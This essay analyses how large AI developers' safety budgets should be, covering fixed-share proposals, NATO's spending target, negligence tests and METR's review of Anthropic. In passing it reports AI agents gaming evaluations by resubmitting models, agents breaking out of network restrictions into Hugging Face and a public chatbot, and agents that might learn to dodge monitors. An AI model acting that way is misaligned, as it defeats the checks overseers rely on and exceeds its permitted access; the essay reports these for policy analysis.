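Government spending can also crowd out private research by raising pay. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that government research spending goes partly into higher salaries for scientists and engineers, which makes research more expensive for companies that get no grant. He estimated that ignoring this could make research policy look 30–50% more effective than it is. The problem would probably be worse in AI safety, where few people can do the most specialised work.

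None of these studies is about AI safety, so the size of the effect there is unknown. It probably depends on the kind of work. Developers have to test a new model for dangerous abilities before they can responsibly sell it, so a grant for those tests may mostly save them money. Few companies would pay for research that helps all their competitors equally, so public money for that work should displace much less private spending. An outside test could even make a developer spend more if AISI found a weakness that the company then had to fix.

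When a government pays for a company's safety tests, the company can spend the money it saves on something else. If a government gives a developer $100 million for safety and the developer cuts its own safety budget by $60 million, total safety spending rises by only $40 million. If the developer moves that $60 million to capability research, the grant has increased spending on capability research more than spending on safety.

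## When a fixed share of the budget is a useful target

A government can guard against this kind of substitution by requiring a developer to spend at least a fixed share of its own budget on safety. Proposed shares range from 5% to a third. Nobody derived these figures by comparing marginal benefit with marginal cost, but a fixed share can still be a sensible rule in some circumstances.

### Three proposals

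The highest figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors released in 2023 and Science published in its final form in May 2024. The paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. That share covers reducing bias and making AI reflect the values of the many populations it will affect, as well as safety research such as oversight, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities.

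"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" notes that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. It also argues that developers can make models more capable by training bigger ones with more compute, but can't solve the safety problems that way. This is a good reason to give safety its own budget, but it doesn't explain why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half. The paper calls a third "comparable" to spending on capabilities, which is true only if roughly another third goes to something else. Otherwise, capability research would get twice as much as safety.

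For Anthropic, a third would be a big change. It is more than five times the 6% of research compute that the company counted as safety work in its July sample. (The proposal also covers salaries and work on ethics, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.)

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, from July 2023, committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The words "to date" made this a fixed amount that would not grow as OpenAI bought more compute. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the commitment was for 20 units in total, or an average of 5 a year. If it later used 500 units a year, those 5 units would be 1% of its compute.

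The AI Futures Project would set minimum shares by law. A developer would have to use perhaps 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research or compute donations to safety nonprofits, leaving 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start lower, at about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies in effect used it all for capabilities, and would rise once the rules seemed to work.

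These minimums are mainly meant to slow capability research, so 25% isn't an estimate of how much safety research is worth doing. The group assumes that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute in capability research, which would bring capability research's effective share to about 10%.

### What became of the 20% pledge

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to the promised compute and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget rounds.

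Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team got only around 1–2% of the compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI strictly broke its promise, because the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. A team with 1–2% would still have been on schedule under the last reading. OpenAI had also said that it expected many teams to contribute, so one team's allocation may not have been the company's whole effort. Still, if OpenAI meant to catch up later,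 it had little reason to keep turning down the team's requests when the team was so far below the promised level.

According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments over compute. A percentage with no timetable, counting rule or auditor did little for the team after he left. But it did help outsiders check OpenAI's promise, because Kahn could ask his sources whether the team had received 20% and they could answer. If OpenAI had promised only "substantial" compute, it could have claimed that 1% met that promise.

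### When a constant share is the best budget

There is a simple case in which the best safety budget really is a fixed share. Take a developer that divides a fixed total between capability spending, C, and safety spending, S, and suppose that the value of the result is

C^a × S^b

Here a is roughly the percentage by which value rises when capability spending rises by 1%, and b is the same for safety spending. An extra dollar of safety spending raises value by a proportion b/S, and taking that dollar from capability research lowers it by a/C. The developer should therefore move money until b/S = a/C, which gives

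S/(C + S) = b/(a + b)

The best share is a third if b is half of a, and a fifth if b is a quarter of a. It doesn't depend on the total budget, so a developer whose budget grows tenfold should keep the same share. The developer should keep the same share even if safety researchers' pay doubles, although the money will then buy only half as much of their time.

Under the formula, 6% is the best share for safety only if raising capability spending by 1% adds as much value as raising safety spending by nearly 16%. Someone who finds that implausible has reason to want a larger share, but nobody has measured a or b for a frontier developer.

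Advertising has a similar rule. Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner showed in *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality* (1954) that a firm maximises profit when

advertising ÷ revenue = advertising elasticity ÷ price elasticity

The advertising elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%, and the price elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If these are 0.1 and 2, the firm should spend 5% of its revenue on advertising. It can keep to 5% as it grows, as long as its customers keep responding in the same way.

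A firm can estimate both elasticities by changing its prices or its advertising and watching sales. An AI developer could similarly vary its safety budget and measure the effect on common failures, such as an agent deleting files it shouldn't touch, but it can't do this for catastrophes. The evidence for a fixed share could therefore be much better for everyday reliability than for preventing catastrophes.

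The multiplicative formula also assumes that capability is worthless without any safety spending. That may be nearly true of an agent that no company would otherwise dare to use unsupervised, but not of a chatbot that would be useful and mostly harmless anyway.

### When the best share falls or rises

Suppose a developer needs a particular set of tests and security measures that cost $200 million a year regardless of the company's size, and nothing beyond them would help. The best safety share is 20% when its total budget is $1 billion and 2% when the budget reaches $10 billion. The developer would have spent the right amount throughout, even though safety's share fell by 90%. Keeping the share at 20% would have wasted $1.8 billion a year at the larger budget.

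The best share can also rise as the budget grows. If the safety work needed quadruples whenever the total budget doubles, a developer that rightly spent 5% on safety at $1 billion should spend 10% at $2 billion. Keeping the share at 5% might look responsible, but it would fund only half of the work needed.

A fixed share of the budget suits some kinds of safety work better than others. The cost of screening chatbot traffic grows roughly with the traffic, and the cost of monitoring AI agents grows with the number of actions they take, so it is natural to budget for both as a percentage of the compute being monitored. The cost of testing whether a model can help make a virus depends more on how many models the company trains and how thorough the tests are than on the cost of the training runs.

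The AI Futures Project itself argues against holding the shares constant. It expects that a constant limit on capability research would gain most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when going too fast is more dangerous and the models can do more of the safety research. The group would adjust the minimum shares as measured capabilities changed, and would ideally replace them with a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

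### Committing before anyone knows the marginal benefit

A limit on risk requires someone to estimate the risk, and a developer can try to persuade the assessors that it is low. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety leaves less to judgement. The AI Futures Project notes that such a rule applies to every company equally, so a hostile government would find it harder to use against one of them, and that corruption would be easier to catch. The group also worries that a limit on near-term risk would give companies too little reason to fund research that produces results only years later. A minimum safety share at least keeps some compute available for that research.

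Checking what share of a budget goes to safety still depends on sorting safety work from capability work. Dean and Larsen expect that penalties for false disclosures would make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully to protect themselves. But they warn that companies could shift capability research to outside compute without anyone intending to deceive.

A company can also commit to a fixed share now, before it knows the ideal amount. People save for retirement this way, putting aside a tenth of their pay without knowing how long they will live. They will probably miss the ideal amount, but they may still do much better than people who wait until they can calculate it.

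The formula for constant shares gives an idea of how much value a developer loses from a wrong guess. The table shows the value a developer gets as a percentage of what it would get with the best share, assuming that a and b add to 1.

| Share spent on safety | If the best share is 2% | If the best share is a third |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 51 |
| 5% | 99 | 67 |
| 20% | 86 | 95 |
| A third | 73 | 100 |

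Raising the safety share from 2% to 5% lowers the value by about 1% if 2% was the best share, and raises it by about a third if the best share is a third. A low minimum is therefore worthwhile even for someone who doubts that safety research needs much money. A minimum of a third is riskier. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely, and cared equally about percentage losses in each, would do better with 20% than with any other share in the table. These results depend on the multiplicative formula, which assumes that safety spending is indispensable, and a sceptic could reject that assumption.

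Gan tests such a commitment in the model of a lab that can take safety compute from customers or from capability research. A regulator must set constant shares before learning which of 13 sets of assumptions is true. The sets differ in how productive safety research is, whether its findings still protect against stronger models, whether it also advances capabilities, and whether danger continues after the period ends. *Regret* is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is under the regulator's shares than under the best constant shares for the true set.

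The regulator gives safety 14.5% of compute if the limit on lost service is the same as before and customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees. Regret is then essentially zero in the ten versions without capability spillovers, and it stays below 0.3 percentage points there even with larger limits on lost service, or if customers can't use the freed compute.

With spillovers, regret reaches 5.9 points, and 8.4 points in the worst case across the larger limits. This is because a regulator who knew about the spillovers could get more safety compute for the same loss of service. Learning whether spillovers exist would cut the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero. Learning whether safety research is unusually weak wouldn't reduce it.

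Even so, 14.5% may not be worth spending if safety research is weak. With ordinary productivity, that share cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, but with a quarter of that productivity, it cuts the chance only from 97.9% to 96.8%. Regret is zero in both cases, and Gan's regulator, having already decided how much service customers may lose, uses up the whole allowance in both. Someone still deciding whether customers should lose any service would care a great deal about the difference.

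Gan also compares constant shares only with other constant shares. The schedule that puts most of the safety work early lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%, so in this model, holding the share constant raises the risk more than not knowing how productive safety research is.

### NATO's spending target

In 2014 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. Three of them spent that much that year, and by 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to reach 2%. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably explains much of the increase, but the target still helped, because the United States could point to a number its allies had accepted.

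Critics of NATO's target of spending 2% of GDP on defence object that it measures what countries spend, not what their forces can do. *The Politics of 2 Percent* (Jan Techau, Carnegie Europe, 2015) calls the target a poor measure of military capability but politically important. Greece met the target in 2014 while spending more than 70% of its defence budget on personnel, a category that includes pensions. Denmark spent only about 1.2% of GDP, but it had lost more soldiers in Afghanistan, relative to its population, than almost any other ally.

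A target also encourages people to count loosely related spending towards it. In 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related needs such as infrastructure. Italian ministers soon suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might count. An AI developer with a safety quota would face the same temptation, as Chinese firms did when a tax cut depended on how much they spent on research.

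NATO also gives each member a list of the forces it should be able to provide, which makes arguments about the percentage more useful. In 2025, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said his country could provide its share for 2.1% of GDP, while NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, thought it would need 3.5%. Because they disagreed about what the same forces would cost, Spain's later performance can show who was closer.

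A regulator could similarly give AI developers a list of required safety work, such as testing every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before internal use, screening every action their agents take, and meeting a set standard of protection against theft. A minimum share of the budget would help show whether a developer had set aside enough money for this work. A developer that completed the list for less than the minimum would have a good case for an exception.

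### The European Union's alternative

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, sets a standard of "appropriate resources" instead of a percentage. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. These companies commit to giving the people responsible for managing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from such models, resources appropriate to the risks from the company's own models. The resources include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge, and senior management must oversee how the company allocates them.

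This wording is closer to a comparison of marginal benefit and marginal cost than any percentage is. It lets a developer with weak, well-contained models spend less than one whose models can break into computer systems. It also covers staff, which a share of compute leaves out. But managers are the first to judge what is appropriate, and they may give too little weight to harm to other people. A regulator who disagreed would need to show which necessary work had not been done.

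Published shares could help the regulator decide where to look. If a developer's safety share fell from 6% to 3% in a year, the regulator could ask why. One developer might show that it still tested every model as thoroughly as before and that the share fell only because its training runs had grown. Another might have stopped testing half of its models, and the regulator could ask it to justify that decision.

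## The evidence a judgement needs

A developer that stopped testing half of its models would have to show what those tests used to catch and what it gained by dropping them. Anyone who calls a whole safety budget too low or too high needs the same kind of evidence, on five questions:

- How large is the risk, and who bears it?
- How much of that risk would the next unit of safety work remove?
- What would that unit of work displace?
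- Would new money add to safety work, or replace money that someone else would have spent?
- Would the work also speed up capability research?

The answers don't have to be precise. If the next dollar prevents between $3 and $30 of harm and would be worth one dollar elsewhere, the budget is too low anywhere in that range. But if the range runs from 3 cents to $30, the budget could be too low or too high, and the present evidence on catastrophic risks is closer to this wider range.

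### The size of the risk

When a harm is common, a developer can measure it from records. It can count how often its agents delete the wrong files, for example, estimate the average loss, and see who bore it. No such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, and its absence so far is only weak evidence that it is unlikely. If the yearly chance is constant, after n years without a catastrophe we can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 3/n. It would take about 3,000 years without one to establish, at that confidence, that the chance is under one in a thousand.

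Expert surveys fill the gap with opinion. Outside reviewers can do a little better because they look at particular models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The reviewers had seen private data, so this is decent evidence about the risks in July. But "low" isn't a number that can be used in a calculation, and most of the case for a larger budget rests on models that came later or don't exist yet.

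Who bears the risk is easier to estimate, at least for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

### What the next unit of work removes

In the ideal experiment, researchers would choose models at random to receive more safety work than others, then count the harm each group caused. A developer could nearly do this for frequent failures. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of a million and a new safeguard halves that rate. The developer would need about 50 million tasks with the safeguard and 50 million without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

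Detecting a change in the rate of more frequent events takes far less data. Anthropic's monitor blocked roughly 700 agent decisions a day in August. If the company gave half its agents a training fix that halved the rate of blocked actions, it could probably see the effect within a day. Blocked actions aren't harms, though, and a fix might reduce them by teaching the agents to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

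The marginal value of human review would be even easier to measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second Anthropic system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people. Anthropic could pay people to read the next 50. If the first 50 contained ten real problems and the next 50 contained nine, another reviewer would look worthwhile. If the next 50 contained none, and a random sample of the remaining records showed that the ranking wasn't missing the bad ones, the money should probably go elsewhere.

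Nobody appears to have published a test like this from a frontier developer. The best published experiments vary research effort instead and measure the results on tests.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The most informative of these experiments used AI agents as the researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix the behaviour in a small open-weight model.

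Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The agents shared their results and kept working for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

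(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would score one half. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another would get 16% rather than the ordinary average of 34%. A method that brought no improvement on one or more tests got zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

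The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they did better than the original model in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its result. The agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, so its success was partly luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison and note that researchers at frontier laboratories might have done better with more time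 and stronger incentives.

Even so, an agent used only about $4 of AI inference per hour, while the researchers were paid $150 per hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The $960 excludes the training chips, about 75 hours of chip time for 150 half-hour attempts, and the work of building and checking the tests.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier experiment, from April 2026, with a similar result. Nine agents worked on an AI safety research problem for 800 hours in total, used roughly $18,000 of compute, and recovered 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. If the researchers also cost $150 an hour and worked 40 hours each, each percentage point they recovered cost about $520, compared with about $190 for the agents.

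These are average costs. A budget decision also needs an estimate of what the last few hours added, and there is some evidence on this in the August study. Larger training sets didn't improve the scores, so paying for more data of the same kind would have been a waste. A second and third test were probably worth paying for, because methods tuned on only one test didn't generalise. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. When they removed the literature review, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system's two scores, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as sharing results seemed to add.

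### From a test score to a lower risk

Getting from a better score to less harm takes several further steps, and the study measured only some of them. Suppose a fix removes 40% of failures on a test, 60% of that improvement carries over to real use, and half of what carries over survives later training. Suppose also that this kind of failure accounts for 5% of the developer's expected loss. The fix then lowers the expected loss by

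0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.6%

For Alder, the invented laboratory with $2.71 billion of expected loss remaining, that would be worth about $16 million. Even if the last factor were a hundred times smaller, the fix would be worth $160,000, far more than the one or two thousand dollars a run costs. The run would be worthless only if one of the factors were very close to zero.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now train their agents. Developers also can't tune a model against a failure that nobody has thought to test for, and some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. If most of the catastrophic risk comes from failures like these, fixing sycophancy in a small chatbot could leave that risk nearly unchanged.

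The monitoring system also found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating. An agent that did try might produce excellent scores without improving safety.

Scores on a single audit are not enough to show that production safety work is wasteful. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, raising its score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The seven-point difference does not capture everything the full training achieved, because Claude Sonnet 5 was working directly on that audit, which covers ten failures, while the full training had to address everything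 else as well.

Two of the study's three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which would benefit if people believed that AI could do alignment research cheaply. The team published its code and benchmarks, so outsiders can check much of the work on open models. The test on Opus 4.8 is harder to repeat because it used an unreleased version of the model.

### Signs inside a laboratory

An evaluator who can't measure the return on safety work directly can still look for signs that good work is going undone, but each sign also has a possible explanation other than under-investment, which the evaluator needs to rule out.

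Rejected projects are probably the most useful evidence. If a laboratory ranks its safety proposals and funds the top twenty, an evaluator can ask independent experts how much worse the twenty-first is. Better still, she can track how projects just above and below the cutoff turn out. In 2011, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did something similar for grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Winning a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere, so the small increase may reflect the availability of other funding more than the usefulness of the research.

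**Queues for compute** show that a team wants more chips, but nearly every team does. OpenAI's refusals of its Superalignment team's requests were worrying because the team had far less compute than OpenAI had promised. Without such a promise, an evaluator would compare waiting times across teams and ask what the delayed experiments were for. A three-week wait matters if the experiment is meant to test a model that goes on sale in two weeks.

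**Known faults left unrepaired** are better evidence, because someone has already found work that needs doing. The age of the serious ones matters more than their number. Anthropic has repaired more than 18,000 security flaws, which suggests that faults had accumulated and that the company is now paying to fix them.

**Incident reviews** can show whether an affordable measure would have prevented real harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company cut its research clusters off from the internet and extended its monitoring to most uses of its frontier models. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new system. If those measures were available earlier at a similar cost, OpenAI was probably doing too little to contain its agents before July.

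This inference looks stronger in hindsight than it is, because the fault that caused an accident seems obvious afterwards. A reviewer should therefore check what staff had proposed before the accident and why managers had turned it down. A second failure of the same kind is stronger evidence than the first. In September, for example, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

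### Displaced work, additional money and spillovers

Developers could record, in the logs that Dean and Larsen want them to keep, which jobs wait when a safety experiment runs. Those records would show how many chip-hours of other work the experiment displaced, but not what those chip-hours were worth to society.

To find out whether money is additional, we need to know what would have happened without it. A funder could compare successful applicants with those who just missed out, as Jacob and Lefgren did, and include each developer's own spending in the comparison. This would work better for academic groups and nonprofits than for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

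Researchers could measure some capability spillovers at almost no extra cost, because the tests that Chen and colleagues used to reject damaging methods could also reveal methods that made a model more capable. The tests would not detect a larger spillover. A system of agents that can search for better safety training could presumably search for better capability training too.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

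For that reason, how much AI is speeding up AI research also matters to the safety budget. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on this. Over about eleven weeks, METR's researchers saw test scores of unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

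METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from test scores was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

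METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. This affects how much safety work a fixed share of compute supports. Suppose Anthropic kept safety at 6% of research compute and its total research compute grew no faster than before. If its models now improve twice as fast, safety gets half as much compute per step in capability as it would have at the old pace. To restore the old amount per step, the share would have to rise to 12%, or to between 7.8% and 18% across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up.

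That calculation assumes that every step needs the same amount of safety work and that a chip-hour of safety research achieves no more than it used to. If AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps everyone else, 6% may be as good as it was. The August study gives some reason to hope that it does for failures with good tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. I think the most important thing to find out about a constant share is whether AI helps safety research as much as other work, which METR's review wasn't designed to measure.

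The review did show how much outsiders miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

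Outside access can also change what a company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version in line with METR's updated review.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. An evaluator should be just as wary if safety staff say that their work has halved the risk.

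Anthropic had the right to redact the public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could give others a road map for going faster. This concern is fair, since publishing evidence about safety budgets can also help advance capabilities. But without the redacted evidence, readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

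### Comparing a precaution with the harm it prevents

Courts regularly decide whether someone took too little care without working out the ideal amount. In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour, was holed by a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo. Nobody had been on board to raise the alarm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if

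B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make the accident less likely, the sensible comparison is with the fall in P, multiplied by L. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to cut a training cluster off from the internet, and this lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million break-in from 10% to 2%. The precaution prevents $4 million of harm on average, so a developer that skipped it took too little care.

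The Hand formula applies the marginal test to one precaution at a time, so nobody has to know the best budget. But testing one precaution at a time can't show that the total budget is too small, because the developer might be able to pay for the missing precaution by dropping a useless one. The formula works best for precautions that someone has already identified and priced, which leaves out most exploratory research. It also requires a probability of harm, which may be disputed when the harm is a catastrophe.

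British workplace safety law requires more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The employer must show this disproportion. The courts have never fixed a ratio, but guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, mentions factors of 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for workers and 10 for high risks to the public.

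With a factor of 2, each of the three invented laboratories would have to keep spending until the next dollar avoided only 50 cents of expected loss:

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present safety budget | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Budget when the next dollar avoids $1 of loss | $1.84 billion | $0.69 billion | zero |
| Budget when the next dollar avoids 50 cents of loss | $2.19 billion | $1.04 billion | $11.75 billion |

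Birch goes from spending too much to spending slightly too little, though the facts haven't changed. Cedar would have to spend $11.75 billion to avoid $7.5 billion of expected loss, which looks wasteful if everyone's dollars count equally. The spending is easier to defend if the people in danger never agreed to the risk, or if Cedar's own estimate of the danger is probably too low.

### A safety level to reach before work goes on

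Neither legal test requires Cedar to stop, even though most of its danger would remain. A required level of safety does, because it limits the remaining risk. If a regulator allowed at most $0.5 billion of expected loss, Alder could comply by spending $1.84 billion. Cedar would have to spend about $92 billion, so in practice it would have to find a better method or abandon the project.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a requirement of this kind. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from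 research to internal use, and another before release. It acknowledged that this slows releases.

Under such a rule, the right budget is whatever it costs to pass, and the regulator doesn't need to know what an extra dollar would achieve. The share of compute that goes to safety becomes almost irrelevant. OpenAI would have had the same reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra whether safety had taken 2% of its compute or 20%.

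A required level can still be too lax, letting a developer pass while leaving out cheap precautions that the Hand formula would demand. It can also be so strict that it costs more than the harm it prevents and makes customers wait for useful models that were safe enough. A developer may also find it cheaper to learn to write convincing safety cases than to learn to make safe models.

The rule also needs a condition for when it applies. OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from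 techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI publishes, and the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

IFP, an American think tank, suggests a different response once automated research crosses a threshold into severe risk. Policy would then encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous activities to making that research safer, or to spreading the use of existing AI. This ties extra safety work to a measured danger, but deciding how much to move still requires a judgement about marginal benefit. The dispute over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold suggests that the danger won't be easy to measure.

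### A laboratory that reports 6 percent

Anthropic has published the most evidence of any laboratory, so it is the best one to check against the list. It reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July.

| What a judgement needs | State of the evidence | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research compute | Known for one week | The company's own count, under its own rule |
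| Size of the risk | Partly known | METR judged the risk from the July models low, without giving a number |
| Who bears it | Partly known | Accounts that show what the company could pay, but no estimate of harm to outsiders |
| Risk removed by the next unit of work | Unknown | Test scores for ten failures, mostly in small models |
| What that unit displaces | Partly known | Broad uses of compute and a six-week training delay, but no value for either |
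| Whether new money is additional | Unknown | Studies of other kinds of research |
| Whether the work speeds capability | Partly known | The company counts evenly mixed work as capability work, but publishes no estimate of spillovers |

This evidence cannot show that 6% is too low or too high. Someone can still make a good case about a particular piece of work, such as a cheap repair the company has put off for a year.

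The evaluators Anthropic plans to bring inside could fill some of the gaps within a few weeks. They could read a random sample of the agent records that no person now sees, list the oldest serious security faults, and ask for the safety proposals that managers turned down in the last two quarters. If those proposals were mostly weak, the case for under-investment would be much weaker. If a dozen of them were cheap, ready to start and aimed at failures that had already happened, Anthropic would have to explain why it was spending the money and chips on something else.
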